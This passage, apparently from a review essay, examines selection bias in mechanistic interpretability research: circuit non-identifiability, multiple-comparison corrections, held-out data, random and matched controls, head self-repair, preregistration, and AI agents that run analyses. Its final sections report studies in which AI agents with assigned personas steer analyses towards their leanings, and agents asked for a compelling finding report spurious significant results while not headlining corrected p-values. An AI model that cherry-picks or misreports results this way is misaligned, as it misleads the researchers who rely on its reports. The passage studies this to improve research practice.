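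Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it gets at least a certain share of answers right without trying every input. Across 100 trained networks, the minimum they could prove from the coset account was 0% every time. With the new account, it averaged 50.4%, and the proof took about a third of the time needed to check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The minimum was nearly 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the network did not work as the new account described.

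Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% does not prove an explanation false, because turning an informal account into a proof also involves choices. It is more worrying that when they repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that could not have worked as the coset account describes, the results were in the same direction as before. Interventions that seem to confirm an explanation may therefore also be compatible with its rivals.

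Lan and colleagues cite this dispute to show why the field needs auditing standards, since both original papers had passed peer review. The dispute gives some support to each side. Different starting points did lead to different explanations, as critics would expect, and the tests in each paper did not reveal what was missing. But the explanations were partial descriptions of one mechanism, and a third team found the connection within about a year. The dispute also suggests that some non-identifiability is temporary, because two accounts that seemed to fit equally well became distinguishable once researchers demanded an explanation of every weight. They could do this because the networks were tiny and mathematicians already understood the task completely. Even then, about half of the networks remained unexplained.

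### Results that would favour each position

The most informative experiment would combine the two 2026 studies. Researchers would search one model with several methods, keep only circuits that perform the behaviour well, match them for size, and run the transfer test between them.

Failed transfer, as seen between the two cues, would support the view that different choices find different mechanisms. If that view is right, disabling one mechanism should also leave other routes to the behaviour, as the critics predict. The copying circuits did not fit this prediction. When Makou and colleagues removed only a circuit's connections, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six. Although the circuits looked different, removing any one of them left no complete second route to the behaviour.

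If different choices lead to the same mechanism, circuits from different methods should share a core that accounts for most of their performance, and each circuit's remaining connections should be useful in the others. The flip rate should also fall sharply once researchers discard incomplete circuits and compare the rest at equal size.

Non-identifiability is harder to establish in a large model, where two explanations may seem inseparable only because nobody has found the right test. The best evidence for it would be two explanations that describe different internal steps and both keep passing as researchers add new inputs, use finer interventions and require each explanation to account for the parts of the model it leaves out. If these stricter tests instead kept narrowing the explanations towards one, as happened in the dispute about shuffles, the problem would look more like a lack of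 strict tests.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method that could help, because it compares mechanisms without first describing them. The method creates variants of two models by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour, then checks whether each model's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other model. If it doesn't, the two models probably work in the same way. The result is a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the activity does not distinguish the two models.

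They first tried it on models built to follow one of six known procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, but pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged only 0.01. On the Mary task, pairs within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family averaged 0.73 or more, while pairs across the two families averaged 0.13. This matches earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

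The method compares whole models, so it would need changes to compare two circuits in one model. It also depends on knowing which parts do not matter. For the Mary task, Sun and Toneva took that information from published circuits, so a circuit that left out something important could distort the result.

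## What exhaustive sweeps, held-out data and controls correct

Defenders of targeted search can answer many criticisms by recommending better methods. A researcher can test every candidate component, measure the strongest ones again on new data and compare them with randomly drawn ones. These steps remove some kinds of selection bias almost entirely. They do much less about others, because a researcher who takes all three steps can still use narrow prompts, test components only one at a time or leave the MLPs out of the candidates.

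### False alarms among 144 heads

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behaviour, and a researcher ablates each one and tests for an effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) points out that at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 5% of tests give a significant result even when there is no effect. The researcher should expect 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives and, if the errors are independent, is almost certain to get at least one.

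The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.05 / 144 ≈ 0.00035, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 5% or less. But an effect must now be about 3.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of about 2, so the researcher will miss more weak but real effects. With the 2,880 pairs of head and position on a 20-token prompt, an effect must be about 4.3 standard errors from zero. Language model researchers can usually make up for this by using more prompts, since four times as many prompts halve the standard error.

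The correction changes which heads pass, but it doesn't make the measured effects more accurate. The largest of 144 pure-noise effects will average about 2.6 standard errors above zero, and the five largest will average about 2.2. If the standard error is 2 percentage points of accuracy, removing one of these five useless heads will seem to lower the model's accuracy by more than 4 points on average. On new prompts the errors are different, and the average drop is zero. A researcher who reports the original 4 points is double dipping, using the same prompts to choose the heads and to measure their effects.

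Double dipping can also distort a comparison that played no part in the selection. In a simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, conditions A and B had the same true effect. Choosing a brain region because it responded more to A than to D, then comparing A with B in the same data, still gave a significant difference (p < 0.01), because the choice favoured places where noise had raised the response to A. Choosing the region from independent data removed the distortion. Similarly, if a researcher picks attention heads because they matter more for copying than for poetry, reusing the same copying prompts to compare copying with arithmetic would bias the comparison.

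False positives look stronger in smaller samples. When Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated unrelated variables, the correlations that reached significance by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

### Five heads against a thousand random draws

Huang combined an exhaustive sweep, held-out data and random controls in one experiment on GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang split the 200 prompts in half before measuring any attention heads. Huang then ablated all 144 heads one at a time and used the first half of the prompts to pick the five whose removal hurt performance most.

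Huang measured damage in nats, as the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right word. A loss of *x* nats multiplies the probability by e^(−*x*), so a loss of 0.1 nats leaves about 90% of it and a loss of 1 nat leaves 37%.

On the held-out half, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. That would reduce the word's typical probability from about 0.44, with every head in place, to about 0.29. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. The average reduction for these was 0.029 nats per head, which would leave the probability at about 0.42.

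Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where ablating any head might do more damage than average. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, excluding the selected heads. Ablating these sets raised the loss by 0.051 nats on average. None of the 2,000 sets raised the loss as much as the selected heads did, which gives p = (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001 for each comparison.

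Random components did clearly worse than selected ones here, although the critics had predicted that they would do nearly as well. Held-out data matter more when the ranking of heads is less stable. In this case, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so measurement error had little influence on which heads Huang picked, and double dipping would have done little harm.

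The five heads may still have no special role in copying. To test this, Huang ablated them on simple addition problems and subtracted the damage there from the damage on the copying task. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablating the heads also did about 0.27 nats of damage on addition. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads passed this test (p = 0.001).

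Comparing the two effects directly was the right way to test for a special role. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a common mistake in which researchers find a significant effect in one condition but not in another, and conclude that the effects differ. Huang would have been especially likely to make this mistake if he had measured accuracy. GPT-2 small got 0% of the addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score, and any head whose ablation hurt copying would have looked specific to copying.

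The positions of the selected heads are another reason for doubt. The task is the kind of copying that induction heads perform, yet none of the selected heads is in layer 5, where GPT-2 small has two well-known induction heads. The early heads may do general work that the model needs for almost any text, and induction heads may compensate for one another when a researcher removes only one.

Huang's most worrying result involved an error in an existing program that Huang audited. An attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads and mixes them before adding the result to the residual stream. The program was supposed to remove one head, but it made its cut after the mixing and so removed a slice of the combined output of all 12. None of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the top five from the corrected version.

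The lack of overlap sounds more dramatic than it is. The chance that two random sets of five heads share none is

(139 × 138 × 137 × 136 × 135) / (144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) ≈ 0.84.

We should therefore expect two unrelated lists to have no overlap. Across all 144 heads, the program's measurements had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, which is better evidence that its results were meaningless.

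Held-out data would probably not have exposed the error, because removing the wrong slice does about the same damage on any set of similar prompts. The wrong heads could therefore have passed the replication and also beaten random draws. Huang guarded against this error by checking directly that the program set the chosen head's contribution to zero and left the others unchanged.

### Held-out prompts that are really new

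A random split protects against chance findings, but not against a quirk that all the prompts share. If Wang and colleagues had held out half of their Mary sentences, both halves would have had "and" between the names, and neither would have shown that head 10.7 does copy suppression.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) set a higher standard in *Copying Before Suppression* by testing every head in a model and then checking their selection on held-out data. They studied an early phase of training in which Pythia models prefer the wrong name in the Mary task. At the worst point, the official 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name in only 32% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of that model's 144 heads in turn and kept 21 whose replacement helped. They ranked these on a second set of prompts and then fixed the list. The final test used names and sentence templates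 that had not been used in the selection. Replacing the selected heads' output with an average moved all four tested models towards the right name.

Dahiya and Blondin also treated sentences from the same template as related when they calculated the uncertainty. Makin and Orban de Xivry show why this matters with a study of ten people, each measured twice. Treating the 20 measurements as independent lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63, the correct figure for ten people, to 0.44. A thousand Mary sentences built from 15 templates create the same problem. Dahiya and Blondin also used a stricter measure, which required the right name to gain on an unrelated name as well as on the wrong one. The average effect was still positive in all four models but clearly above zero in only two.

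### Choosing a fair comparison

A random set of components is a fair control only if it resembles the selected set in everything except the property under study. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of control, using AI models that listen to someone describe a picture and judge whether the speaker is cognitively healthy or impaired. In each model, the researchers selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activation frequency differed most between healthy and impaired speakers.

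The researchers compared 24 sets of selected neurons with random sets of the same size in the same layers. Seven had significantly larger effects after correction for multiple tests. In one model, ablating the selected neurons changed 88% of its correct "healthy" verdicts to "impaired", compared with 16% for random neurons. Ablating more active neurons might do more damage whatever their role, so the researchers also matched controls on activity for the eight strongest sets. Six passed this stricter test.

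The same kind of control undermined the claim that information about the speaker was concentrated in the selected neurons. A simple classifier distinguished impaired from healthy speakers very well using the activity of those neurons, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 on one collection of recordings, but it did about as well using random neurons. The information was spread widely through the models, although the selected neurons had unusual influence over the models' output.

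Random controls can also be too easy to beat. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples of each task and testing the circuits on another 200. Ablating a task's circuit generally did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers. They then used the other five tasks' circuits as controls. With one common search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points.

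The components in these circuits mattered, but mostly for the model's behavior in general rather than for a specific task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A sweep of only attention heads would have missed all 14, however many prompts and controls the researcher used.

Li and Subramani got a different result when they divided the MLPs into single neurons. The gap between a task's own circuit and the others grew to 27 to 29 points, but the neurons varied greatly between examples. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits typically made up only about 4% of any one circuit. A researcher who looked only at whole components would have reported a stable circuit with no special link to the task, rather than the specific but unstable one found with neurons.

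The choice of search method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. This supports the critics, because the circuits depended on the method even though every one came from a complete scan of the heads and MLP layers.

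### Networks with random weights

A random set of heads is a poor control for a probe, because almost any part of a network may contain information about the words in the text. Méloux and colleagues instead compare the trained network with copies whose weights they have replaced with random numbers. They apply the same method to each copy and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

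With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. A Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

No layer passed the test in the film-review sentiment experiment described earlier, although the later layers came closer. The researchers also trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Every layer of the trained BERT could look successful against a simple baseline, but only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a smaller margin.

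In another experiment, they used Pythia 160M to test whether a model represents where places are in the world. Here they kept the vectors the model starts with for each token and randomised only the layers that process them. The starting vectors already contained some information about location. By the final layers, the trained model's activity predicted the coordinates better than the randomised versions did, so the trained layers had added to what the starting vectors provided.

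What researchers randomise therefore determines what the test can rule out. If they only shuffled the labels on the film reviews, a BERT with random weights would pass, because its activity contains information about the words. Randomising the weights rules out findings that come from the text and the network's structure alone, including the equivalent of the dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues still call this "a very low bar". A layer can pass because training put information there, even if the model never uses that information. Several layers, or several incompatible explanations, can also pass together.

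### Heads that cover for each other

Ablating every head one at a time can produce a misleading ranking even with unlimited data, because networks often compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed from a model that was recalling facts, another increased its contribution. Wang and colleagues had already found "backup" heads of this kind in GPT-2 small.

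Compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares each head's direct contribution to the output with how much the output changes when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this pattern, but removing them still had a small, noticeable effect. A precise sweep can therefore detect such heads, though it will rank them too low.

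Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the ranking depends on the direction of patching. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a Mary sentence and a comparison sentence in which no name appears twice. In one sweep they patched the run on the Mary sentence, disrupting one head at a time, and in the other they patched the run on the comparison sentence, restoring one head at a time. The difference between the two results shows how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model:

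interaction = effect of disrupting the head − effect of restoring it.

Head 9.9 is one of the name movers, heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Restoring it raised the preference for the right name by 2.575, while disrupting it lowered the preference by only 0.294. It ranked 1st of 144 heads when restored and 12th when disrupted. Four heads that Wang and colleagues had classed as backups ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, but between 15th and 128th when disrupted.

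Restoring heads can also miss parts of the circuit. Nine heads that help the model notice the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when the researchers disrupted heads, but only one did when they restored them. This is because these heads supply information that other heads need, and the comparison sentence has no repeated name to detect. This is a real example of the problem in Heimersheim and Nanda's thought experiment. A researcher who ran only one of the two sweeps would have tested every head and still missed part of the known circuit.

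Running both sweeps takes 288 tests per pair of prompts instead of 144. A large interaction indicates that a head's effect depends on other parts of the model, but doesn't identify those parts. Three of the four backup heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another head, 10.2, had a small interaction but became about six times as important once the researchers removed the name movers as a group.

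Disrupting all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.75 from disrupting only the 26 heads in the published circuit. The other 118 heads raised that preference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was disrupted. A label such as "helpful" or "harmful" may therefore be true only for a particular state of the other heads.

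A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, and perhaps all 487,344 sets of three. For larger sets or larger models, researchers must again use earlier knowledge to choose which groups to test. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they had already worked out what the name mover heads did. This supports the defenders' view that exhaustive and targeted searches depend on each other.

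### Information spread over several positions

Similar redundancy can occur across token positions. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five solved examples of a task, such as putting a word in capitals, followed by a new word. A simple classifier could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the model's activity at the last token of the examples. But replacing the activity at that position with activity from a different task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Deleting the activity at that position in layer 14 didn't reduce the model's accuracy either.

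When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activity at every position in the five examples at once, at layer 8, the model switched tasks in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the answer positions worked almost as well (94%), while replacing only the question positions had no effect. Replacing one to three answer positions also had no effect, and replacing ten worked about 10% of the time. Without the test of all positions at once, a researcher could easily have concluded from the earlier results that the examples' internal activity has no influence on the task.

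The 96% figure is itself selected, since it comes from a single pair of tasks that suited the method. Over all 56 pairs, the average success rate for the answer positions was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the form of the answer, not a general idea of the task. In one test, adding a full stop to the capitalised word prevented the switch. The full results support a narrower claim than the 96% figure suggests, but they still show that a null result at one position is weak evidence about the effect of several positions together.

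Even a complete search over sets of positions soon becomes impractical, because twenty positions form 1,048,575 non-empty sets and each would need a test at every layer.

### A head found, but not explained

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used many of these checks and still could not identify the mechanism. They studied AION-1, a model that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a measure of how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. The model's predictions account for 93.1% of the variation in redshift when it is given both brightness measurements and images, compared with 86.9% when it is given brightness measurements alone.

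To learn how the model uses the images, the researchers first swapped in images of other galaxies and patched each of the model's 12 layers. The first layer was the only one that could both restore the model's full accuracy on its own and destroy that accuracy when disrupted alone, so they concentrated on its 12 heads.

A probe identified head 1 as the best source of information about how far a galaxy's light extends, and separate tests on altered images confirmed that the model uses this property. But ablating head 1 had almost no effect, so the probe had pointed to the wrong head. The model didn't depend on head 1 because the other 11 heads together contained nearly the same information.

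Ablating each head in the layer pointed to head 3 instead. Removing it lowered the model's score by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the next head. With the other 11 heads in the layer fixed at their average output, the model still scored 92.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether selection could explain the result. They had run 72 tests, covering 12 heads on the full set of galaxies and on five subsets, and they applied the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. Head 3 remained significant in all six sets. Four other heads also remained significant on the full set, but their effects were tiny. With more than 13,000 galaxies, almost any real effect can be significant. They had originally used the test galaxies to decide when to stop training the part of the model that makes the final prediction. When they repeated the analysis without this overlap,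 head 3 still ranked first, with almost the same effect.

Next they used a fast approximation to screen all 144 heads in the model, then ablated the five outside the first layer that looked most important. The largest effect was 0.5 points. Judging by this screen, the targeted search had found the most important single head, which supports the defenders of targeted search.

However, the researchers could not work out what head 3 does. They tested whether it measures dust, corrects colours for dust in our own galaxy, follows a known feature in galaxies' light, maps structure within the image or resolves conflicts between images and brightness measurements, but none of these explanations fitted. They also looked for later heads that might pass on its contribution. Cutting its connection to any single later head they tried removed at most 7% of its effect, and holding four of those heads fixed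 together removed about 3% on the most dust-affected galaxies.

They did not search the MLPs, and the contribution could also travel through many weak connections or directly to the output. The sweep showed where an important part of the computation happens, but not how the model carries it out. Similarly, a researcher might find a head that a chatbot needs in order to refuse requests and still not know whether the head detects harm, recognises a style of request or prepares the wording of the answer.

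### Remaining errors

The table lists the main kinds of selection and the method that best addresses each.

| Selection | What corrects it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the few tests that pass out of many | A stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests | Missed weak effects, and significant effects too small to matter |
| Choosing and measuring components on the same data | Held-out data | Quirks that all the prompts share, and errors in the intervention |
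| Searching only some layers or heads | An exhaustive sweep | Types of component outside the sweep, such as MLPs |
| Testing parts or positions one at a time | Patching in both directions and testing groups | Most large groups, which are too numerous to test |
| Treating any damage as evidence of a special role | Matched controls and comparisons with other tasks | Differences that the controls don't match, and tasks nobody tried |
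| Treating information that a probe can read as something the model learned | Networks with random weights | Information that the model learned but doesn't use |
| Using narrow prompts | New templates and a wider range of text | Rare cases that the wider range doesn't include |
| Publishing only the successes | None of these methods | An unknown rate of failure |

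## Preregistration, full reporting and automated search

Better experiments don't reveal how many other searches failed and went unpublished. Reformers in other sciences have addressed this problem by having researchers commit to a plan before they begin a study and having journals decide whether to publish it before the results are known. Interpretability researchers could adopt the same reforms, but these take time and don't broaden a narrow search.

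### Committing to a plan before looking

A preregistration is a plan that researchers publish before they collect data. In interpretability, it would specify the model, prompts, layers, token positions, component types and metric, as well as the conclusion researchers would draw from each possible result.

*Practical routes to preregistration* describes registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before data collection. If they approve it, the journal guarantees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the agreed methods. The researchers can still add exploratory analyses at the end. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it. The format reduces the bias towards successes because the journal decides before anyone knows the results. AI venues did not require even ordinary preregistration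 when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should.

A preregistration for a refusal study might read: "We will study Llama 3 8B. We have already tried steering it at layers 12 to 16. We will calculate a candidate refusal direction for each of six token positions (the last token of the request and the five formatting tokens after it) at each of the 32 layers, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. We will choose the direction whose removal most reduces refusals on 200 other harmful requests. We will test all 192 directions on 500 harmful requests from new templates, half of them disguised. We will call the chosen direction the main one only if removing it at least halves refusals and no candidate nearly perpendicular to it reduces them by more than a tenth. We will publish all 192 results and label any further analysis as exploratory."

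Publishing the results for every location searched, with the chosen one marked, shows readers how much the choice mattered. If removing the chosen direction at layer 14 lowers refusals by 80 percentage points and removing the best direction at layer 20 lowers them by 78, there is little reason to single out layer 14. A sharp peak at layer 14 would be better evidence that that layer is special.

Researchers who preregister only layer 14 avoid forking paths but will still miss a mechanism at layer 20. The full map covers both layers, but the plan above would not separate attention from MLPs. Researchers can also preregister a multiverse analysis, as Mahale did for circuits in GPT-2 small.

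Two other recent studies show what full reporting can look like. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which examines which rules a language model retains during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers also named in advance results that would count heavily against their claims. Seven of these applied, and two of those occurred. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies how researchers evaluate automated explanations of neurons. The team wrote out three possible conclusions before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400, and they list the analyses they had not preregistered.

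### Evidence from other fields

*Preregistration in practice* describes three earlier comparisons in psychology, all of which found fewer positive results in preregistered work. The largest gap was between registered reports, with 44% positive results, and ordinary papers, with 96%. The other two comparisons, which also included ordinary preregistrations, found 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. In one of them, the median effect size was 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the rest. However, *Preregistration in practice* also compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related ones, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies.

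Parapsychology is an unusual test case because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers from the field, found that 28.4% of 232 tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, which is within the margin of error of the rate for registered reports.

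Researchers in these comparisons were not randomly assigned to preregister. Those who chose to may have been more careful anyway, or may have tested less likely hypotheses. The evidence is strongest for registered reports, where the journal also agrees not to reject a paper because its results are disappointing.

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found departures in all but two. Only one study disclosed all of its departures. Later, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, 28% of its sample, had followed the plan or disclosed every change. Departing from a flawed plan may improve a study, but readers can judge the change only if they know about it.

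Fear of losing credibility may discourage disclosure. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would make their work less credible, and more than half worried about losing flexibility. Of those who had preregistered, 17% said they had encountered the credibility problem. *Reproducibility* reports that preregistration can increase stress and lengthen projects, but that researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

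The evidence that preregistration harms creativity is weak. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But they could rate only papers that exist, so their ratings cannot show whether strict plans prevented some discoveries.

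### Planning when experiments are cheap

In psychology, the cost of recruiting people limits how many analyses researchers can try on new data, but interpretability researchers can run another test in seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that preregistration is valuable when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily keep searching until something works. The opposing view is that preregistration has little value for such experiments because anyone can repeat them.

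Vaccaro studied the behaviour of AI models rather than their internal activity, but the choices multiply in a similar way. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to be drawn towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have selected three models that gave similar results and presented them as a robustness check. Sharing the code would have let others repeat those three tests but wouldn't have revealed the tests left out.

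Researchers can also cheat by searching first and then preregistering the analysis that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but honesty is hard to enforce. The problem is serious for a much-studied model such as GPT-2 small. A stronger test would be to apply the registered plan to a model released after the registration date, or to prompts that another group writes and keeps secret until the plan is registered.

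Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which a rule written in advance uses early results to determine the next step. For example, a researcher could commit to steering at the middle layer if a probe scores at least 70% there, and otherwise at the layer where the probe scores highest. The data still influence the choice of layer, but the researcher can run the whole rule on shuffled labels and measure how often it produces a false alarm, which is impossible if the choice depends on their judgement on the day.

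### Public review and auditing guidelines

Lan and colleagues propose continuing review after publication, on a public platform where interpretability researchers would post the replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and criticisms of single plots that they now leave in forum threads, chat servers and private messages. In one of their examples, a researcher commented on a forum post that a different test of the circuit for the Mary task recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, but someone who read only the paper would not have known there was a question.

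Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, support each guideline with experiments and revise it as evidence accumulated. Lan and colleagues suggest preventing cherry-picking by evaluating explanations on random samples or complete datasets and reporting negative cases. This would make success rates easier to estimate, though it would not broaden a narrow set of prompts.

A study can be easy to reproduce and still be wrong about which components matter. In one imagined example, auditors check a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. They repeat the main experiments with new random seeds and similar prompts, and get much the same results. But the study measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite one.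 The auditors reject the conclusion and ask for a new evaluation with preregistered metrics.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, because the checklist may omit whatever is wrong with the study. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and to be only one part of an evaluation.

Some researchers fear that standards would restrict a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that the community should remove any rule it cannot justify, and they think early interpretability research benefited from having few rules. Their larger problem is that the platform needs many active users, whom they have not yet recruited. Researchers also currently gain little prestige from checking other people's work.

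### Different beliefs, different results

AI agents that write and run code could do much of the work that now goes undone. An agent can sweep every layer, log every result and repeat the work on a new model. But it can also try hundreds of analyses and report only the most impressive one.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how an agent's assigned beliefs affect its analysis. They used survey data that 42 human research teams had already analysed to see whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to conclude that it does, while those with pro-immigration views tended to find the opposite. The average gap between their estimates was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

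Miao and colleagues gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question. They used a short paragraph to assign each agent a pro- or anti-immigration persona and tell it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups again reached opposed conclusions, with a gap of 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

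According to the agents' logs, the two groups had almost identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. Given similar negative estimates, one anti-immigration agent treated the result as evidence for its view, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and tried to adjust for them. Either reaction is defensible, so the agents' leanings were hard to detect from the final reports. Across this question and three others, 86% of the agents' analyses passed an AI review. In a sample of 40 analyses, a majority of human reviewers found no major error in 78%. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

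### Newer agents still select

The effect of personas may not hold for newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Sonnet 4.6. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona.

But asking agents for an interesting result was enough to cause selection. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Four recent agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of the datasets. Three of them corrected nearly all of these results for the number of tests they had run, but they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding. Their corrections were also unreliable, because the number of tests an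 agent ran depended on what it had already seen in the data.

Researchers can measure this kind of selection because, unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues let an agent choose an analysis and then run that analysis on many random subsamples of the data. They divide the subsamples into those where the result looks at least as strong as the original and those where it looks weaker. Fresh copies of the agent then analyse subsamples from both groups. If *p* is the original p-value, *r*₁ is the share of copies that choose the same analysis in the stronger group, and *r*₀ is the share in the weaker group, then

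corrected p-value = *p* *r*₁ / (*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀).

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are equal and the p-value stays the same. In one test on the immigration data, the original p-value was 0.0123. The copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 stronger subsamples and 32 of 500 weaker ones, which gives

(0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030.

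The agent had favoured the analysis when it looked good, but the result remained significant after correction. In the simulated trials where there was no effect to find, the method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-finding rate from 98% to 5.1%.

The correction misses some real effects. When the researchers gave the programme a moderate effect on employment, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, whereas a test of employment fixed in advance detected it in 78.8%. A researcher who already knows what to test is therefore more likely to detect a real effect by preregistering that test. The method also fails when the copies rarely repeat the original choice. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets without an effect, no copy repeated it, so the researchers could not estimate the corrected p-value.

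An interpretability researcher could adapt this method by rerunning an agent on different subsets of prompts to see whether it selects layer 14 only when the result there looks strong. This would measure how much selection had exaggerated the evidence for layer 14, but it would not reveal a second mechanism at layer 20.

### Agents that explain circuits

Some AI agents already do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built with Claude Opus 4.1, that was given the components of circuits from six published analyses. For each component, the agent proposed several explanations, tested them with experiments and settled on a description. Another language model judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the human researchers'.

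The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of experimental results in one pass. The scores therefore gave little evidence that designing its own experiments had helped the agent. Claude also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

The published answers were sometimes doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model a previous-token head because of its behaviour on the Mary task. The agent's experiments did not consistently support that label, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored higher than one that noticed the problem. Grading agents by their agreement with earlier papers therefore rewards them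 for reproducing any selection bias in those papers.

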